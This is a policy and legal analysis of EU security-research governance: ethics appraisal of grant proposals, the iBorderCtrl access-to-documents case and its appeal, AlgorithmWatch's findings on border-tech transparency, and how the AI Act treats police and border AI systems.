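The two studies give stronger evidence that outside reviewers find ethics issues that applicants miss. Buljan and colleagues found that, in the proposals that received conditions, experts identified about 18,300 ethics issues and applicants about 8,000. In De Waele's data, reviewers imposed conditions on 2,721 of the proposals whose applicants had declared no issue, or more than a third of them. In Horizon Europe, the funder's staff could clear similar applicants without any expert reading their plans.

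Both groups of researchers treated the experts' judgement as the standard, so their figures cannot show whether the experts missed anything. Applicants and experts both rarely identified misuse. That may be reasonable for fellowships in chemistry or history, but it means the data provide little evidence of how well reviewers handle surveillance technology.

### Whether the review changes projects

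The number of projects refused is a poor measure of a review that is meant to improve research. *ESR* (2021) describes an American university's scheme in which AI researchers could not receive certain grants until they had discussed with a panel how their project might harm society. The panel often raised dual use and harm to minority groups. Of the researchers who responded to surveys and interviews, 58 percent felt that the process had influenced their project's design.

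The evidence is self-reported and comes from one university, but it shows that a review can influence projects without rejecting many of them. The panel did this by giving feedback, but EU screeners cannot give feedback on a proposal they clear. For most Horizon Europe projects, any improvement must come from the applicants' own self-assessment.

The Commission also relies on ethics committees at universities and other institutions. It tells screeners that standard practices with a clear legal and ethical framework need no full EU assessment, because local, regional or national bodies can handle them. This works for hospital trials, where committees have decades of experience. In computer security, however, researchers interviewed for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) reported that most review boards lacked the expertise to advise on more technical studies and usually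 did not examine them in detail. Some researchers had no board to consult. A local committee might check the consent forms for a face-recognition trial without assessing the system's error rates.

In the Commission's defence, the reviewers are independent of the consortium, the promises in a self-assessment are binding, and the funder can end a grant if a project breaks them. Lighter treatment of routine cases should also leave more time for difficult ones. De Waele and colleagues cite a 2016 assessment, prepared for the Commission by Kinderlerer and a co-author, as suggesting that Horizon 2020 reviewers were imposing too many data protection requirements.

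But these safeguards depend on someone checking what happens after the grant is signed. According to Buljan and colleagues, almost all the ethics requirements in the fellowship and training schemes were due after signing. De Waele and colleagues knew of no ethics audit in seven years. The threat of losing a grant may make researchers follow the rules even if the Commission seldom withdraws one. To show that the threat works, the Commission would need to publish what its checks found and what projects changed as a result, preferably with separate figures for security research.

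Outsiders cannot easily check a project's ethics themselves, because the ethics reports may be confidential too, as they were in iBorderCtrl. The public may then be unable to see a system's faults or tell whether the reviewers noticed them.

### What falls between ethics and security

The European Commission's *Potential misuse of research* (2021) divides misuse between the two procedures. Applicants should use the security table for results that could help criminals or terrorists, or lead to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the ethics table for other misuse, including surveillance technology that could restrict people's rights. Fernandez-Ranada still described the same division in March 2026.

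On paper, every problem belongs under either security or ethics, but in practice the same act can fit both. For example, a stalker who uses a voice-matching tool to find a former partner is committing a crime, which makes it a security question, but the Commission lists harassment under ethics. An applicant could raise the problem in one table, in both, or in neither if each member of the team assumes a colleague has covered it.

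It is harder to decide who should review the risk of misuse by a government. Suppose a consortium develops a camera system for border guards, and a partner later sells it to a state that uses it against opposition politicians. The security experts may regard the sale as an ethics question because the buyer is neither a criminal gang nor a terrorist group. The ethics reviewers may regard it as a matter for export control, which the Commission lists among the ways to reduce misuse. Both views are defensible, but as a result nobody might ask whether the consortium should build the system at all.

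The procedures can also work against each other. Under both procedures, the Commission suggests limiting publication as a remedy for misuse. Limiting publication makes sense for a list of airport vulnerabilities, but it is a much less satisfactory remedy for a surveillance tool that could restrict civil liberties, because the people at risk would then know less about the tool. The Commission also suggests other measures for such tools, including a human rights impact assessment and the involvement of human rights experts, but applicants may choose among them.

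The ethics adviser must come from outside the project, so the consortium has to arrange the adviser's access to any restricted deliverable. Without access, the adviser to the voice-tool project could insist on a test for accent bias but be unable to read the results.

Neither group of experts is clearly responsible for finding out whether the finished system works. The security experts do not repeat the technical evaluation. The ethics guide requires applicants to demonstrate that their AI is robust and safe, but reviewers read the proposal before the main tests. A project officer may see the results later and ask an expert about them. If nobody asks, a high error rate could go unquestioned as a technical detail.

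The ethics and security reviews happen at roughly the same time, and the programme guide describes no step in the ethics appraisal where ethics experts comment on the security report. For topics flagged as security-sensitive, they may at least see the applicant's own security section, which according to Misiak is in the part of the proposal they read. A joint meeting on the most sensitive projects would let the ethics and security experts settle who is responsible for each kind of misuse. Before the security labels go into the grant agreement, they could also decide which results an ethics adviser must be able to read.

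## What the public can obtain through access-to-documents law

EU law gives the public a right to ask for the ethics reports and test results that a consortium submits to its funder, even if the consortium keeps them confidential. Regulation 1049/2001 covers every document held by an EU institution or an agency such as REA, whether its own staff wrote it or somebody else sent it in. The law therefore covers a deliverable once the consortium has submitted it, but not a log of failed tests that never leaves a company's computers.

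### How a request works

EU citizens have a right of access to documents, and so do people who live in a member state and organisations with a registered office there. Institutions may accept requests from anyone else, but the regulation does not oblige them to. A traveller from outside the EU who faces a lie detector at the border may therefore need somebody in the EU to ask on their behalf.

The procedure has four steps:

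1. The requester writes to the institution and describes the documents, without having to say why they want them. The institution has 15 working days to reply and can take another 15 in exceptional cases, such as a very large request.
2. Officials check each document against a list of exceptions. If a company or another outsider wrote it, they consult the author unless the answer is obvious. When only some passages would cause harm, they must black those out and release the rest.
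3. A requester who receives a refusal, or only part of a document, has 15 working days to send a "confirmatory request", which asks the institution to reconsider. The institution has the same time to reply as before.
4. If the institution still refuses, or does not answer, the requester can sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman. The court can annul the refusal. The Ombudsman can only recommend release, but a complaint is free and requires no lawyer.

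A confirmatory request, which asks an institution to review its first answer, can change that answer. In one case that reached the European Ombudsman, the Council of the EU maintained its refusal but found another document covered by the request. The Commission gives confirmatory requests to a separate team in its Secretariat-General, and its report on the regulation describes this as ensuring "an independent administrative review" of the first answer. In the iBorderCtrl case, however, REA made both the initial and the confirmatory decision itself.

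### The exceptions

Under some exceptions, the institution must release a document despite the harm if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Under others, it must refuse access if disclosure would cause harm, regardless of the public interest. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the exception protects | Example from security AI | Can an overriding public interest defeat it? |
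|---|---|---|
| Public security, defence, international relations, economic policy | A list of objects that an airport scanner misses | No |
| Privacy and the integrity of the individual | The names of people who took part in a trial | No |
| Commercial interests, including intellectual property | A company's face-matching method | Yes |
| Court proceedings and legal advice | An opinion by the Commission's lawyers | Yes |
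| Inspections, investigations and audits | The file of an ethics audit in progress | Yes |
| The institution's own decision-making | A draft decision on ending a grant | Yes, and the harm must be serious |

Officials normally have to explain how release would "specifically and actually" harm the protected interest, and a hypothetical risk is not enough. For certain categories of document, the courts let officials apply a general presumption, which allows them to refuse the whole category without examining each item.

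### Breyer's request

iBorderCtrl received €4.5 million from the EU, according to ARTICLE 19's *EU: Court denies full transparency about emotion recognition* (2023), a statement by a group that campaigns for freedom of expression. The project was to run for three years from September 2016. Its lie detector analysed tiny facial movements as travellers answered questions before entering the EU, according to DeBandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary of the litigation. REA said that the consortium was only testing new technologies in controlled border scenarios and was not building a working system for real customers.

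On 5 November 2018, Patrick Breyer asked the Commission for the documents on how the project had won approval and those the consortium had produced since. The Commission passed his request to REA, which refused most of it on 23 November. Breyer sent a confirmatory request three days later and agreed that REA could black out people's names, which largely removed privacy from the dispute.

REA gave its final answer on 17 January 2019. One of the 15 deliverables it considered was already public. It released three with passages blacked out and withheld the other 11, including the ethics adviser's first report, a study of profiling and the risk of stigmatising people, and a legal and ethical review.

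REA relied on the commercial interests of the consortium's members rather than on public security, although the project dealt with border checks. It argued that disclosure could help competitors anticipate the members' strategies and weaknesses in bids for contracts, copy their methods, or gain an unfair advantage in applying for patents. It also argued that disclosure could make it harder for the members to attract investors and could damage their reputations. REA applied this reasoning to the ethics reports as well as to the technical design.

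Breyer sued in March 2019. The EU General Court set out his arguments in its *Sitzungsbericht* (2020), a summary of the case for the hearing. He argued that the ethical risks of a technology were not a trade secret, and that a university, which had no commercial interests, had written the ethics report. He also cited a recommendation by the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner that authorities publish human rights impact assessments before they use AI of this kind.

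The judges ordered REA to give them the complete documents, which they read but did not show to Breyer. He therefore had to argue against REA about the contents of reports he had not read.

### What the General Court decided in 2021

The EU General Court ruled in Case T-158/19 on 15 December 2021, more than two years after the project was due to end. According to the Italian version of the judgment, *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), the judges examined the deliverables individually or in small groups.

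| Deliverables | REA's answer in 2019 | The judges' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics adviser's first report; study of profiling; legal and ethical review | Withheld | REA was wrong to withhold general passages on law and policy, but could withhold assessments of iBorderCtrl itself |
| Appointment of the ethics adviser | Withheld | REA's reason did not justify the refusal |
| Requirements analysis; system architecture | Withheld | REA was wrong to withhold general material, such as national border procedures, but could withhold the design |
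| Data collection devices | Partly released | REA was wrong to withhold descriptions of technology on the market |
| Two communication plans | Partly released | REA was wrong to withhold most of the promotion aimed at people other than commercial partners |
| Quality management plan; four progress and annual reports | Withheld | REA could withhold them entirely |
| Yearly communication report | Already public | Not in dispute |

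In the ethics and legal reports, the judges separated general questions from the consortium's answers. Part of each report described EU border policy and the relevant law, often with links to public websites. Any developer of an automated lie detector would face the same legal questions, so a competitor would gain nothing from reading these passages. REA could keep secret the passages on how the consortium applied the law to its own tools, because they could reveal how those tools worked.

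This distinction protects companies' methods but also keeps confidential much of what a safety or rights reviewer needs. According to the judges, the study of profiling discussed false positives (honest travellers whom the system flags), false negatives (liars whom it misses), the project's risks and the measures against them. In a statement about his appeal, Patrick Breyer complained that the ruling gave access to general discussion of such technology but not to information about this project's legality, false positives or risk of discrimination.

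REA had also argued that releasing the ethical assessments could damage the partners' reputations. The judges found that the agency had not explained how, at least for the general passages. Anyone who knew the project's publicly stated purpose could work out that it raised ethical and legal concerns, so the existence of those concerns was not a commercial secret.

The file on the ethics adviser's appointment shows why it matters that a judge can read the originals. REA had withheld it, saying it contained ethical and legal assessments of the project's technology. The judges read it and found a CV and the adviser's letter accepting the job. During the lawsuit, REA argued instead that releasing the file could harm the adviser's independence and business interests. The judges rejected this because REA's decision had mentioned only the interests of the consortium's members, and the adviser did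 not work for any of them.

Breyer lost completely on the progress reports, which compared the project's technical results with its targets every six months. REA argued that competitors could use them to avoid unnecessary steps and develop similar technology faster and more cheaply. The judges accepted that the reports contained valuable know-how. However, helping other researchers avoid unnecessary work is also one of the usual reasons for publishing taxpayer-funded research.

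Two parts of the ruling apply well beyond iBorderCtrl. The consortium had marked nearly all the documents confidential under its grant agreement. The judges held that REA could consider this label but could not use it to justify a refusal, and still had to examine each document. REA also warned that researchers would stop applying for grants if the access law covered confidential deliverables. The judges rejected this argument because the law already protects legitimate commercial interests.

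The EU General Court did not decide whether REA could rely on a general presumption against disclosure in future. REA argued for one in court, but the judges did not need to rule on it because REA had examined Breyer's documents one by one. If a later court accepts such a presumption for confidential deliverables, requesters could lose the document-by-document examination that helped Breyer.

The judges also found that REA had ignored Breyer's request for the documents on the project's approval, and annulled its decision on that point. They did not specify which sentences of the other documents REA had to release, so REA again had to separate general analysis from the consortium's know-how.

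The ruling on costs was mixed too. REA had to pay its own costs and half of Breyer's. But before the court ruled, Breyer had removed the black bars from one communication plan and published the full text on his website. The judges criticised him for bypassing the procedure and made him pay for the extra work this had caused REA.

### The public interest in disclosure

Breyer could still obtain the commercially sensitive passages if he proved an overriding public interest. He argued that the public should have access to research it had paid for, and that other scientists needed to test and criticise the results. He added that the project was ethically doubtful, that the press had taken a wide interest in it, and that voters and their representatives should be able to debate a technology whose use would require new legislation. He also argued that the EU should not spend money on a system that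 would be illegal to use.

The General Court agreed that the public had an interest in debating such technology, but did not think this required releasing the withheld passages. Horizon 2020 already obliged consortia to share their results through scientific publications and public summaries. The programme's rules also required participants to respect fundamental rights and the Commission to make sure that they did. The judges added that iBorderCtrl was only a research project, so Breyer's concerns were about possible later use, which people could discuss using the published results.

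The judges also required Breyer to point to specific circumstances that made transparency especially important in this case. A requester does not have to give reasons for wanting a document, but needs strong ones to overcome a commercial objection. This is difficult for an outsider who has not read the analysis of false positives, and so can explain why an alarming figure would matter but cannot say that the analysis contains one.

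### The appeal

Breyer appealed to the Court of Justice in Case C-135/22 P. By then he no longer disputed that the remaining passages were commercially sensitive. He argued only that the public interest should prevail.

The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023, although it found two errors in the General Court's reasoning, according to DeBandt. One was to treat the right of EU institutions and member states to ask for a project's results as one way the system served the public's interest in information. Officials who obtain results this way must keep them confidential, so the public learns nothing from them.

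The General Court's other error concerned fundamental rights. It had reasoned that the project's rules already required everyone to respect them. The Court of Justice replied that a duty to respect rights does not create a presumption that people have done so. Such a duty cannot justify refusing access to documents that someone wants in order to check whether the participants and the EU institutions have met their obligations.

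Neither error changed the result, because the Court of Justice considered that the General Court had included both arguments only for completeness. The General Court's other reasons were enough to support its decision. Public funding could create a genuine interest in access, but it was too general a reason to override commercial interests, and the published results were meant to satisfy scientific and media interest.

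The finding on rights should still help future requesters, because REA can no longer answer a concern about discrimination by pointing out that the grant agreement forbids discrimination. But requesters will need specific reasons for concern, such as evidence that a comparable system performs badly on darker skin.

The case took almost five years, longer than the project itself. The grant agreement required the partners to keep information confidential until four years after the project's planned three-year term, which works out to the end of August 2023, a week before the appeal ruling. The expiry did not help Breyer, because the case concerned a decision from January 2019. But the General Court confirmed that a person can ask again for documents after a refusal, and that the institution must then consider whether changed circumstances have removed the reason for refusing.

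### Breyer's reading of the rulings

Patrick Breyer presented the outcome as a substantial victory. His press release on the day of the appeal ruling, *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, named three principles for future cases. ARTICLE 19 was disappointed by the ruling but listed the same three principles as positives. The 2021 judgment supports some of them more than others.

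The first principle overstates the public's right of access, because officials may withhold more than information about the "tools and technologies" that a project develops. The General Court rejected REA's attempt to withhold entire ethics reports, but it also protected the partners' commercial strategy, division of labour and quality control methods, and it allowed REA to withhold the entire quality management plan.

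The second principle is that a project's results are not automatically trade secrets. This is a fair reading, because the judges required each document to be examined separately and refused to treat the confidentiality label as decisive. But they also held that results can have commercial value, and that both universities and companies can have commercial interests.

The third principle, that the public can have access to documents from projects still under way, is correct but incomplete. iBorderCtrl was still running when REA refused the request, but the judges annulled much of the refusal. However, they also gave the project's unfinished state as a reason why the public debate did not require the withheld passages. A requester can therefore request documents before a project ends, but may find it harder to prove an overriding public interest.

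Breyer does not list the finding on fundamental rights, which may be more useful to other requesters than any of his three principles. DeBandt saw the judgment as a first step towards recognising an overriding public interest in such cases, which the EU courts had long been reluctant to do.

Campaigners also disagreed about one paragraph of the 2021 judgment. EDRi welcomed it as support for democratic oversight of surveillance technology during its development. ARTICLE 19 objected that the court would allow this oversight only after the research had ended. Each was partly right, because the judges recognised a public interest in deciding whether such technology is desirable and deserves public money, but said that the published results were enough for that debate.

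### What the released documents showed

After the first ruling, REA released many documents in full or in part, and Patrick Breyer published them on his website. According to Breyer, they prove that everyone involved knew that using the lie detector would be illegal and unethical. He also accused the partners of treating scientific publications as marketing and spending research money on lobbying.

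The first claim is hard to establish from the documents released under the court's ruling. REA had to disclose the general legal analysis, which can show that the consortium's lawyers knew of serious obstacles to any system of this kind. But it could black out their assessment of iBorderCtrl itself, which would be the best evidence of what they thought of their own project. A report by one partner also cannot show what all the others believed.

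The complaint about lobbying probably draws on the two communication plans. Breyer told the court that the blacked-out passages mentioned promotional talks with public institutions and politicians. The judges, who had read the passages, described part of the text as plans to promote the project to people other than potential commercial partners. They did not call this misuse of funds, and Horizon 2020 required consortia to publicise their results. But taxpayers may reasonably object to a consortium spending part of a research grant on persuading politicians to accept its product. Without the documents, nobody outside could have raised this objection.

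### Later rulings on commercial interests

Since 2023, the EU courts have decided several other disputes over the exception for commercial interests. The cases below show how strictly judges apply it, though none involved research grants.

In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the public must have access to the EU's harmonised technical standards on toy safety, overturning a judgment that had allowed the Commission to withhold them (Agence Europe, *European harmonised technical standards on toy safety must be accessible to public*). *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment* (2024), an entry by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, identifies the issue as whether an overriding public interest outweighed commercial interests, including intellectual property. The requesters won because these standards form part of EU law, which people must be able to read. The case shows that the public-interest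 test can be met, but the same argument would not work for a report on a lie detector, because such a report has no legal force.

In *Judgment of the General Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2024), five applicants, several of them members of the European Parliament, challenged the European Commission's redactions to its COVID-19 vaccine contracts. The EU General Court annulled part of the Commission's refusal to disclose, partly because the Commission had not shown that wider access to certain liability clauses would actually harm the companies. A funder that withholds a test report might have to meet the same standard and show a foreseeable risk.

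The legal publisher Chambers reported that commercial interests prevailed in a more recent case about technical data on BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, and that an appeal was pending. This case may matter most for security AI, because a restricted deliverable is usually more like technical data about a product than a contract or a standard.

### AlgorithmWatch's survey of border projects

iBorderCtrl was only one project, and Breyer had the time and money to litigate. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that investigates automated systems, tried the ordinary route on a larger scale. In AlgorithmWatch's *No Access to Border Tech*, it describes 18 months of research into more than 20 EU-funded projects on border surveillance and migration. Its researchers looked for public deliverables, sent access requests to REA and compared what the projects had promised with what they could find.

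| Project | What AlgorithmWatch found |
|---|---|
| NESTOR | REA released the grant agreement with 170 redacted pages |
| COMPASS2020 | Two minor deliverables were online three years after the project ended |
| EFFECTOR | Five deliverables were online two years after the project ended, none of them on ethics |
| ODYSSEUS | One public deliverable was online after almost two years of work |
| MELCHIOR | No public deliverables were online after more than two years of work |

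Most of these figures come from AlgorithmWatch's *Border Security* (2024), which describes the situation in October 2024. COMPASS2020 received almost €5 million to develop a system for watching the sea with both crewed and uncrewed craft. In ARESIBO, a project on augmented reality for border guards, every ethics deliverable was confidential, including one on creating an ethics board, which the project needed "due to the severity of the ethics issues". After the iBorderCtrl ruling, the European Research Executive Agency would probably struggle to withhold that whole document on commercial grounds, since it resembles the file on the ethics adviser's appointment.

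AlgorithmWatch asked REA in April 2024 why three other projects, EURMARS, FLEXI-cross and iMARS, had published so little. REA replied that no deliverables were missing. It said its staff and outside experts had to review each document before publication, which they did around the end of a reporting period, normally 12 to 18 months long. If they asked for changes, publication took longer. REA did not say whether this had happened in any of the three projects.

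A routine review is a plausible explanation for FLEXI-cross, which was 18 months old at the time. It is less convincing for EURMARS, which had no public deliverables after two years, although some were due by then under its own timetable. It cannot explain the three-year gap for COMPASS2020. However, a consortium may have few deliverables online because most were confidential from the start, and AlgorithmWatch's counts do not always separate those from public deliverables that were late.

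REA also told the researchers to choose no more than ten documents per project. It then treated their requests about several projects as a single request, which reduced the limit to three per project. The regulation allows an institution to look for a "fair solution" with someone who requests a very large number of documents, but it does not mention a limit of ten. Officials must check every page and often consult the consortium, so some limit is understandable. But a requester who can choose only three deliverables, knowing little more than their titles, could easily miss the one that matters. Even under a limit of ten, REA would not have had to consider five of the 15 iBorderCtrl deliverables.

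Some of the documents that REA did release were drafts, and REA warned that the final versions might differ significantly. It also supplied them "for information only", without the right to reproduce them. A journalist who found a high error rate in such a draft would have trouble showing that the figure still applied.

AlgorithmWatch campaigns for more openness and chose which projects to examine. It reports individual obstacles rather than the share of requests that REA refused, so its findings do not show how common each obstacle is. They are still relevant to the iBorderCtrl judgment, in which the General Court said Breyer had not shown that the EU's system for publishing results failed to satisfy the public interest. A future requester could cite projects such as COMPASS2020 as evidence of that failure.

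AlgorithmWatch also documented cases in which research results were already in use at borders. Greece used surveillance outputs from a project called ANDROMEDA, and components from EFFECTOR and D4FLY became part of working border security tools. The General Court had accepted that public debate about iBorderCtrl could wait until its results were published, because the project was only research. Two years after EFFECTOR ended, people outside the project could still find no ethics deliverable from it.

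In the survey, AlgorithmWatch found only one border security proposal under Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe that reviewers had rejected on ethical grounds. They thought the project, EMERALD, had potential military uses. Other proposals that openly named military bodies among their future users received funding. There may be good reasons for the difference, but outsiders cannot judge them without the reviewers' reports.

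### When the ground is public security

Breyer could argue that the public interest outweighed the consortium's commercial interests, but a requester cannot make that argument when REA refuses a document on grounds of public security. Suppose a report shows that a police tool wrongly identifies hundreds of innocent people, but some passages in the report would help criminals evade the police. Under the regulation, REA must withhold those passages however strong the public interest in reading them.

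The requester can still argue that release would not endanger security, or that REA has not given proper reasons or could release part of the document. But EU judges allow institutions wide discretion in this field. They mainly check whether the reasons are adequate, the facts are correct and the assessment is free of obvious error. Some requesters succeed anyway, at least in part, as the rescue organisation Sea-Watch did against Frontex in April 2024, according to Agence Europe.

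A reasonable case for the strict rule is that nobody can take back a released document, and a judge may be poorly placed to predict how a terrorist would use it. AlgorithmWatch nevertheless wants authorities to weigh national security against the public's right to know, and it wants a much lower threshold for an overriding public interest. Judges could lower the threshold for commercial documents by interpreting the current regulation more generously, but EU legislators would have to amend it before anyone could weigh the public interest against security.

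If a document classified CONFIDENTIAL or above concerns security or defence, the institution may release it only with the originator's consent. The institution also needs this consent to list the document in its public register, so an outsider may never learn that the document exists.

The voice-identification project imagined earlier gives an idea of what a request might produce in practice:

| Deliverable | REA's likely ground for refusal | What a requester might obtain |
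|---|---|---|
| Study of the law on voice evidence | None | The whole study, which is already public |
| Recordings of volunteers | Privacy | A description of how the researchers found them, but no recordings |
| Voice-matching software | Commercial interests | General descriptions of existing methods |
| Test report with error rates | Public security, perhaps also commercial interests | The general method, and possibly error rates by accent |
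| Trial on past police investigations | Public security | The legal basis for using the files, if the report discusses it |
| Report on the interception system | Public security | Probably nothing, perhaps not even the title |

The test report would be the most contested document. If REA refused access only to protect commercial interests, the requester could argue that defendants need the error rates to contest voice evidence, and the Court of Justice's finding on fundamental rights would support that argument. If REA refused on public security grounds, the requester would have to show that the figures are harmless, which is possible for differences between accents but not for the shortest call that the tool can recognise.

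Even a refusal has some value because, unlike the SEN label, it must include REA's ground for refusing, which determines which arguments the requester can use. The requester can also submit a new request later, for example once a company has obtained its patent or engineers have repaired a weakness. This is one of the few ways an outsider can make REA reconsider a restriction that has no end date.

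## Which laws apply during the research and after it

A grant agreement binds the consortium, but not every police force that later buys its tool. Once a tool is in use, the main safeguard specific to AI is the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It imposes duties on "providers", who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service, and on "deployers", who use it. Most of the relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists these, including remote biometric identification and many tools for policing, migration and border control.

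The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main high-risk duties, including those for law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), but did not change the exclusions for research, defence and national security.

For the voice-identification tool imagined earlier, the Act would work like this:

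| Stage | Duties under the AI Act | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | None | Not applicable |
| Trial on live calls | Testing plan, regulator's approval, non-public registration | 2 August 2026, though a gap in the law leaves some doubt |
| Any police use | Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Police use that begins on or after 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements and a fundamental rights impact assessment | From the first day of use |
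| Police use that began earlier | The high-risk rules | 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |

### In the laboratory

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The voice consortium could rely on this exclusion until its trial on live calls. Article 2(6) separately excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a university that built a voice-matching model only to study accents could keep running it without coming under the Act.

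As a result, the Act does not require a bias test or a risk assessment during the years when a team chooses its training data. In an EU-funded project, the ethics appraisal fills part of this gap. Data protection law also applies throughout.

Since 27 July 2026, a new Article 4a has allowed developers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias when other data would not be enough. They may not let other parties access the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. These conditions protect the volunteers who supply their voices, but would also stop an independent researcher from repeating the test on the same data to check the consortium's error rates.

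### The field trial

The exclusion for development does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which means trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Running the voice tool on recordings from closed investigations would probably still count as laboratory work, but running it on threatening calls as they reach the police would not.

Article 60 sets the conditions for such a trial:

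- The consortium must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. For police and border systems, this must be a data protection authority or an equally independent body.
- The authority must approve the plan. If it does not reply within 30 days, the consortium may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out.
- The trial may last six months, and the consortium can extend it by another six.
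- Qualified people must oversee the trial and be able to reverse or ignore the system's results.

People in a trial must normally give informed consent. The Act waives this requirement in law enforcement if asking for consent would prevent the test, as it might with anonymous callers to the police. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people tested, and the testers must delete their personal data afterwards.

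Read literally, the rule would prevent the police from acting on a match even if the tool correctly identified a kidnapper. It also protects an innocent caller whom the tool confuses with a suspect. However, once the testers delete the recordings, nobody can check whether they counted the errors correctly.

It is unclear whether Article 60 already binds anyone. It has applied since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A consortium planning a trial for early 2027 could argue that its tool is not yet legally high-risk. Because a regulator could reply that Article 60 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists, a cautious consortium would ask for approval.

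### Police use

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. They cover, for example, using only a profile of someone's personality to predict that they will commit a crime. They would not stop the police from comparing a recorded threat with suspects' voices. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, so a border lie detector like iBorderCtrl's would be high-risk rather than forbidden.

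From December 2027, the provider of a new high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. For most police tools, the provider checks its own compliance. But an outside body must assess a biometric system unless the provider has fully applied recognised technical standards. For biometric systems used by police, that body is the market surveillance authority.

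Article 27 requires the police force itself to assess how the tool will affect fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover who will be affected, what harm they could suffer, how humans will oversee the system and how people can complain. The force must send the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need the authority's approval. The July amendments allow it to reuse parts of its data protection assessment. This avoids duplicate work, but an assessment written to protect data may give little attention to wrongful arrest.

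A force that begins using the voice tool in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, provided nobody changes the design significantly. A force that is the first to use a similar tool a month later must comply immediately. The European Parliament and Council tied the delay to the date on which the first unit of a model went on the market or into service, so other forces that buy an identical system later can also benefit. A supplier therefore has a reason to deliver one unit before the deadline and avoid improving the design afterwards.

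In an emergency, such as an imminent threat to life, the police can use a high-risk system before anyone has assessed its compliance. They must request authorisation during or immediately after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop and discard the results.

### The non-public register

Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, and so must public authorities that use them. Anyone can read most entries, but those for biometric, police, migration and border systems in this field go into a secure section. Only the Commission and the responsible market surveillance authorities can read it. The entries also contain less information:

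| Information | Most other high-risk systems | Police, migration and border systems |
|---|---|---|
| Name, provider and purpose | Public | Regulators only |
| Data the system uses and how it works | Public | Not in the register |
| Summary of the deployer's rights assessment | Public | Not in the register |
| Summary of the plan for a real-world trial | Regulators, and the public if the provider agrees | Not in the register |

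The police force sends the rights assessment directly to the authority, so it is informed despite the secrecy. But journalists and defence lawyers may never learn that the system exists.

A provider may also decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It cannot do this if the system profiles people. The provider must still register the system, but the July amendments removed the summary of its reasons from the registration form. The restricted entry for police systems never required a summary. The provider must keep its full reasoning and show it to regulators on request.

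Some outsiders can see more than the public. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents they need for their work. The European Parliament and Council now direct requests for these documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay and, where necessary, get the documents from the provider or the police. When a police or immigration authority builds its own system, the technical file stays on its premises, and only regulatory staff with the right security clearance may read it. The Act already provides for cleared reviewers, but only for systems past the research stage.

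### Defence and national security

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army, an intelligence service or a private contractor. None of the duties above apply to the voice tool if only an intelligence service uses it, but if a police force uses it to investigate kidnappings, the Act covers that use.

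A single investigation can serve both law enforcement and national security. Police who examine a terrorist threat are investigating a crime, but their government may also describe the work as national security. The authority that wants to use the tool is the first to judge which description fits, and an outsider who does not know about the tool cannot challenge that judgement.

### The case for the exemptions

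Governments base the national security exclusion on the EU treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For military systems, the Act's preamble calls international law the more appropriate framework. The preamble also justifies the research exclusions as a way to support innovation and respect scientific freedom. Many prototypes never leave the laboratory, so requiring a full compliance file for each one would cost money without protecting anyone.

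For police tools, the main argument for secrecy is again that criminals would adapt. In May 2022, European police chiefs publicly called for specific exemptions from the Act. Legislators justified the 2026 delay differently, saying that technical standards and national regulators were not ready, so starting on time would have raised costs unnecessarily.

These arguments do not all support the same exemptions. The fear that criminals will adapt is a good reason to hide how a voice tool works, but a weaker one for hiding a police force's general assessment of wrongful matches. The lack of standards justifies a delay for hospitals and employers as much as for the police, and it is not a reason for secrecy. The treaty argument is strong for intelligence work. However, *Automating Authority* (Jones and Lanneau, 2025) argues that the scope of the exclusion conflicts with existing EU law, and expects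 years of litigation.

### Statewatch's study of the agencies

In their study for Statewatch, Jones and Lanneau analysed the AI Act and hundreds of pages of documents from EU institutions, agencies and working groups, according to Statewatch's *EU's secretive "security AI" plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*. Some of this material came from access-to-documents requests.

They found that officials were building new institutions for security AI with little public debate. One is the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security, a joint body of the EU agencies that deal with policing, borders and criminal justice. Another is the European Clearing Board, an informal group that senior police officers set up to connect national forces with the innovation lab at Europol, the EU's police agency. Neither publishes its agendas or minutes, and both answer formally only to police and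 interior ministry officials.

Jones and Lanneau also report that Europol and the border agency Frontex now have a formal role in setting priorities for the EU's security research programme. This has a practical benefit, because the agencies know which problems their officers face. But it also gives likely users of the research influence over which topics are funded, and police and border bodies already hold places in the consortia.

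The study cites an official planning paper from February 2023 in which the Innovation Hub's team said the Clearing Board had "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act". The changes included exceptions to the mandatory publication of AI systems that the police use or develop. The planning paper is good evidence that police officials lobbied to weaken transparency, but weaker evidence that they caused the changes, because the team had an interest in presenting its work as successful and governments such as France's were pressing for similar exemptions.

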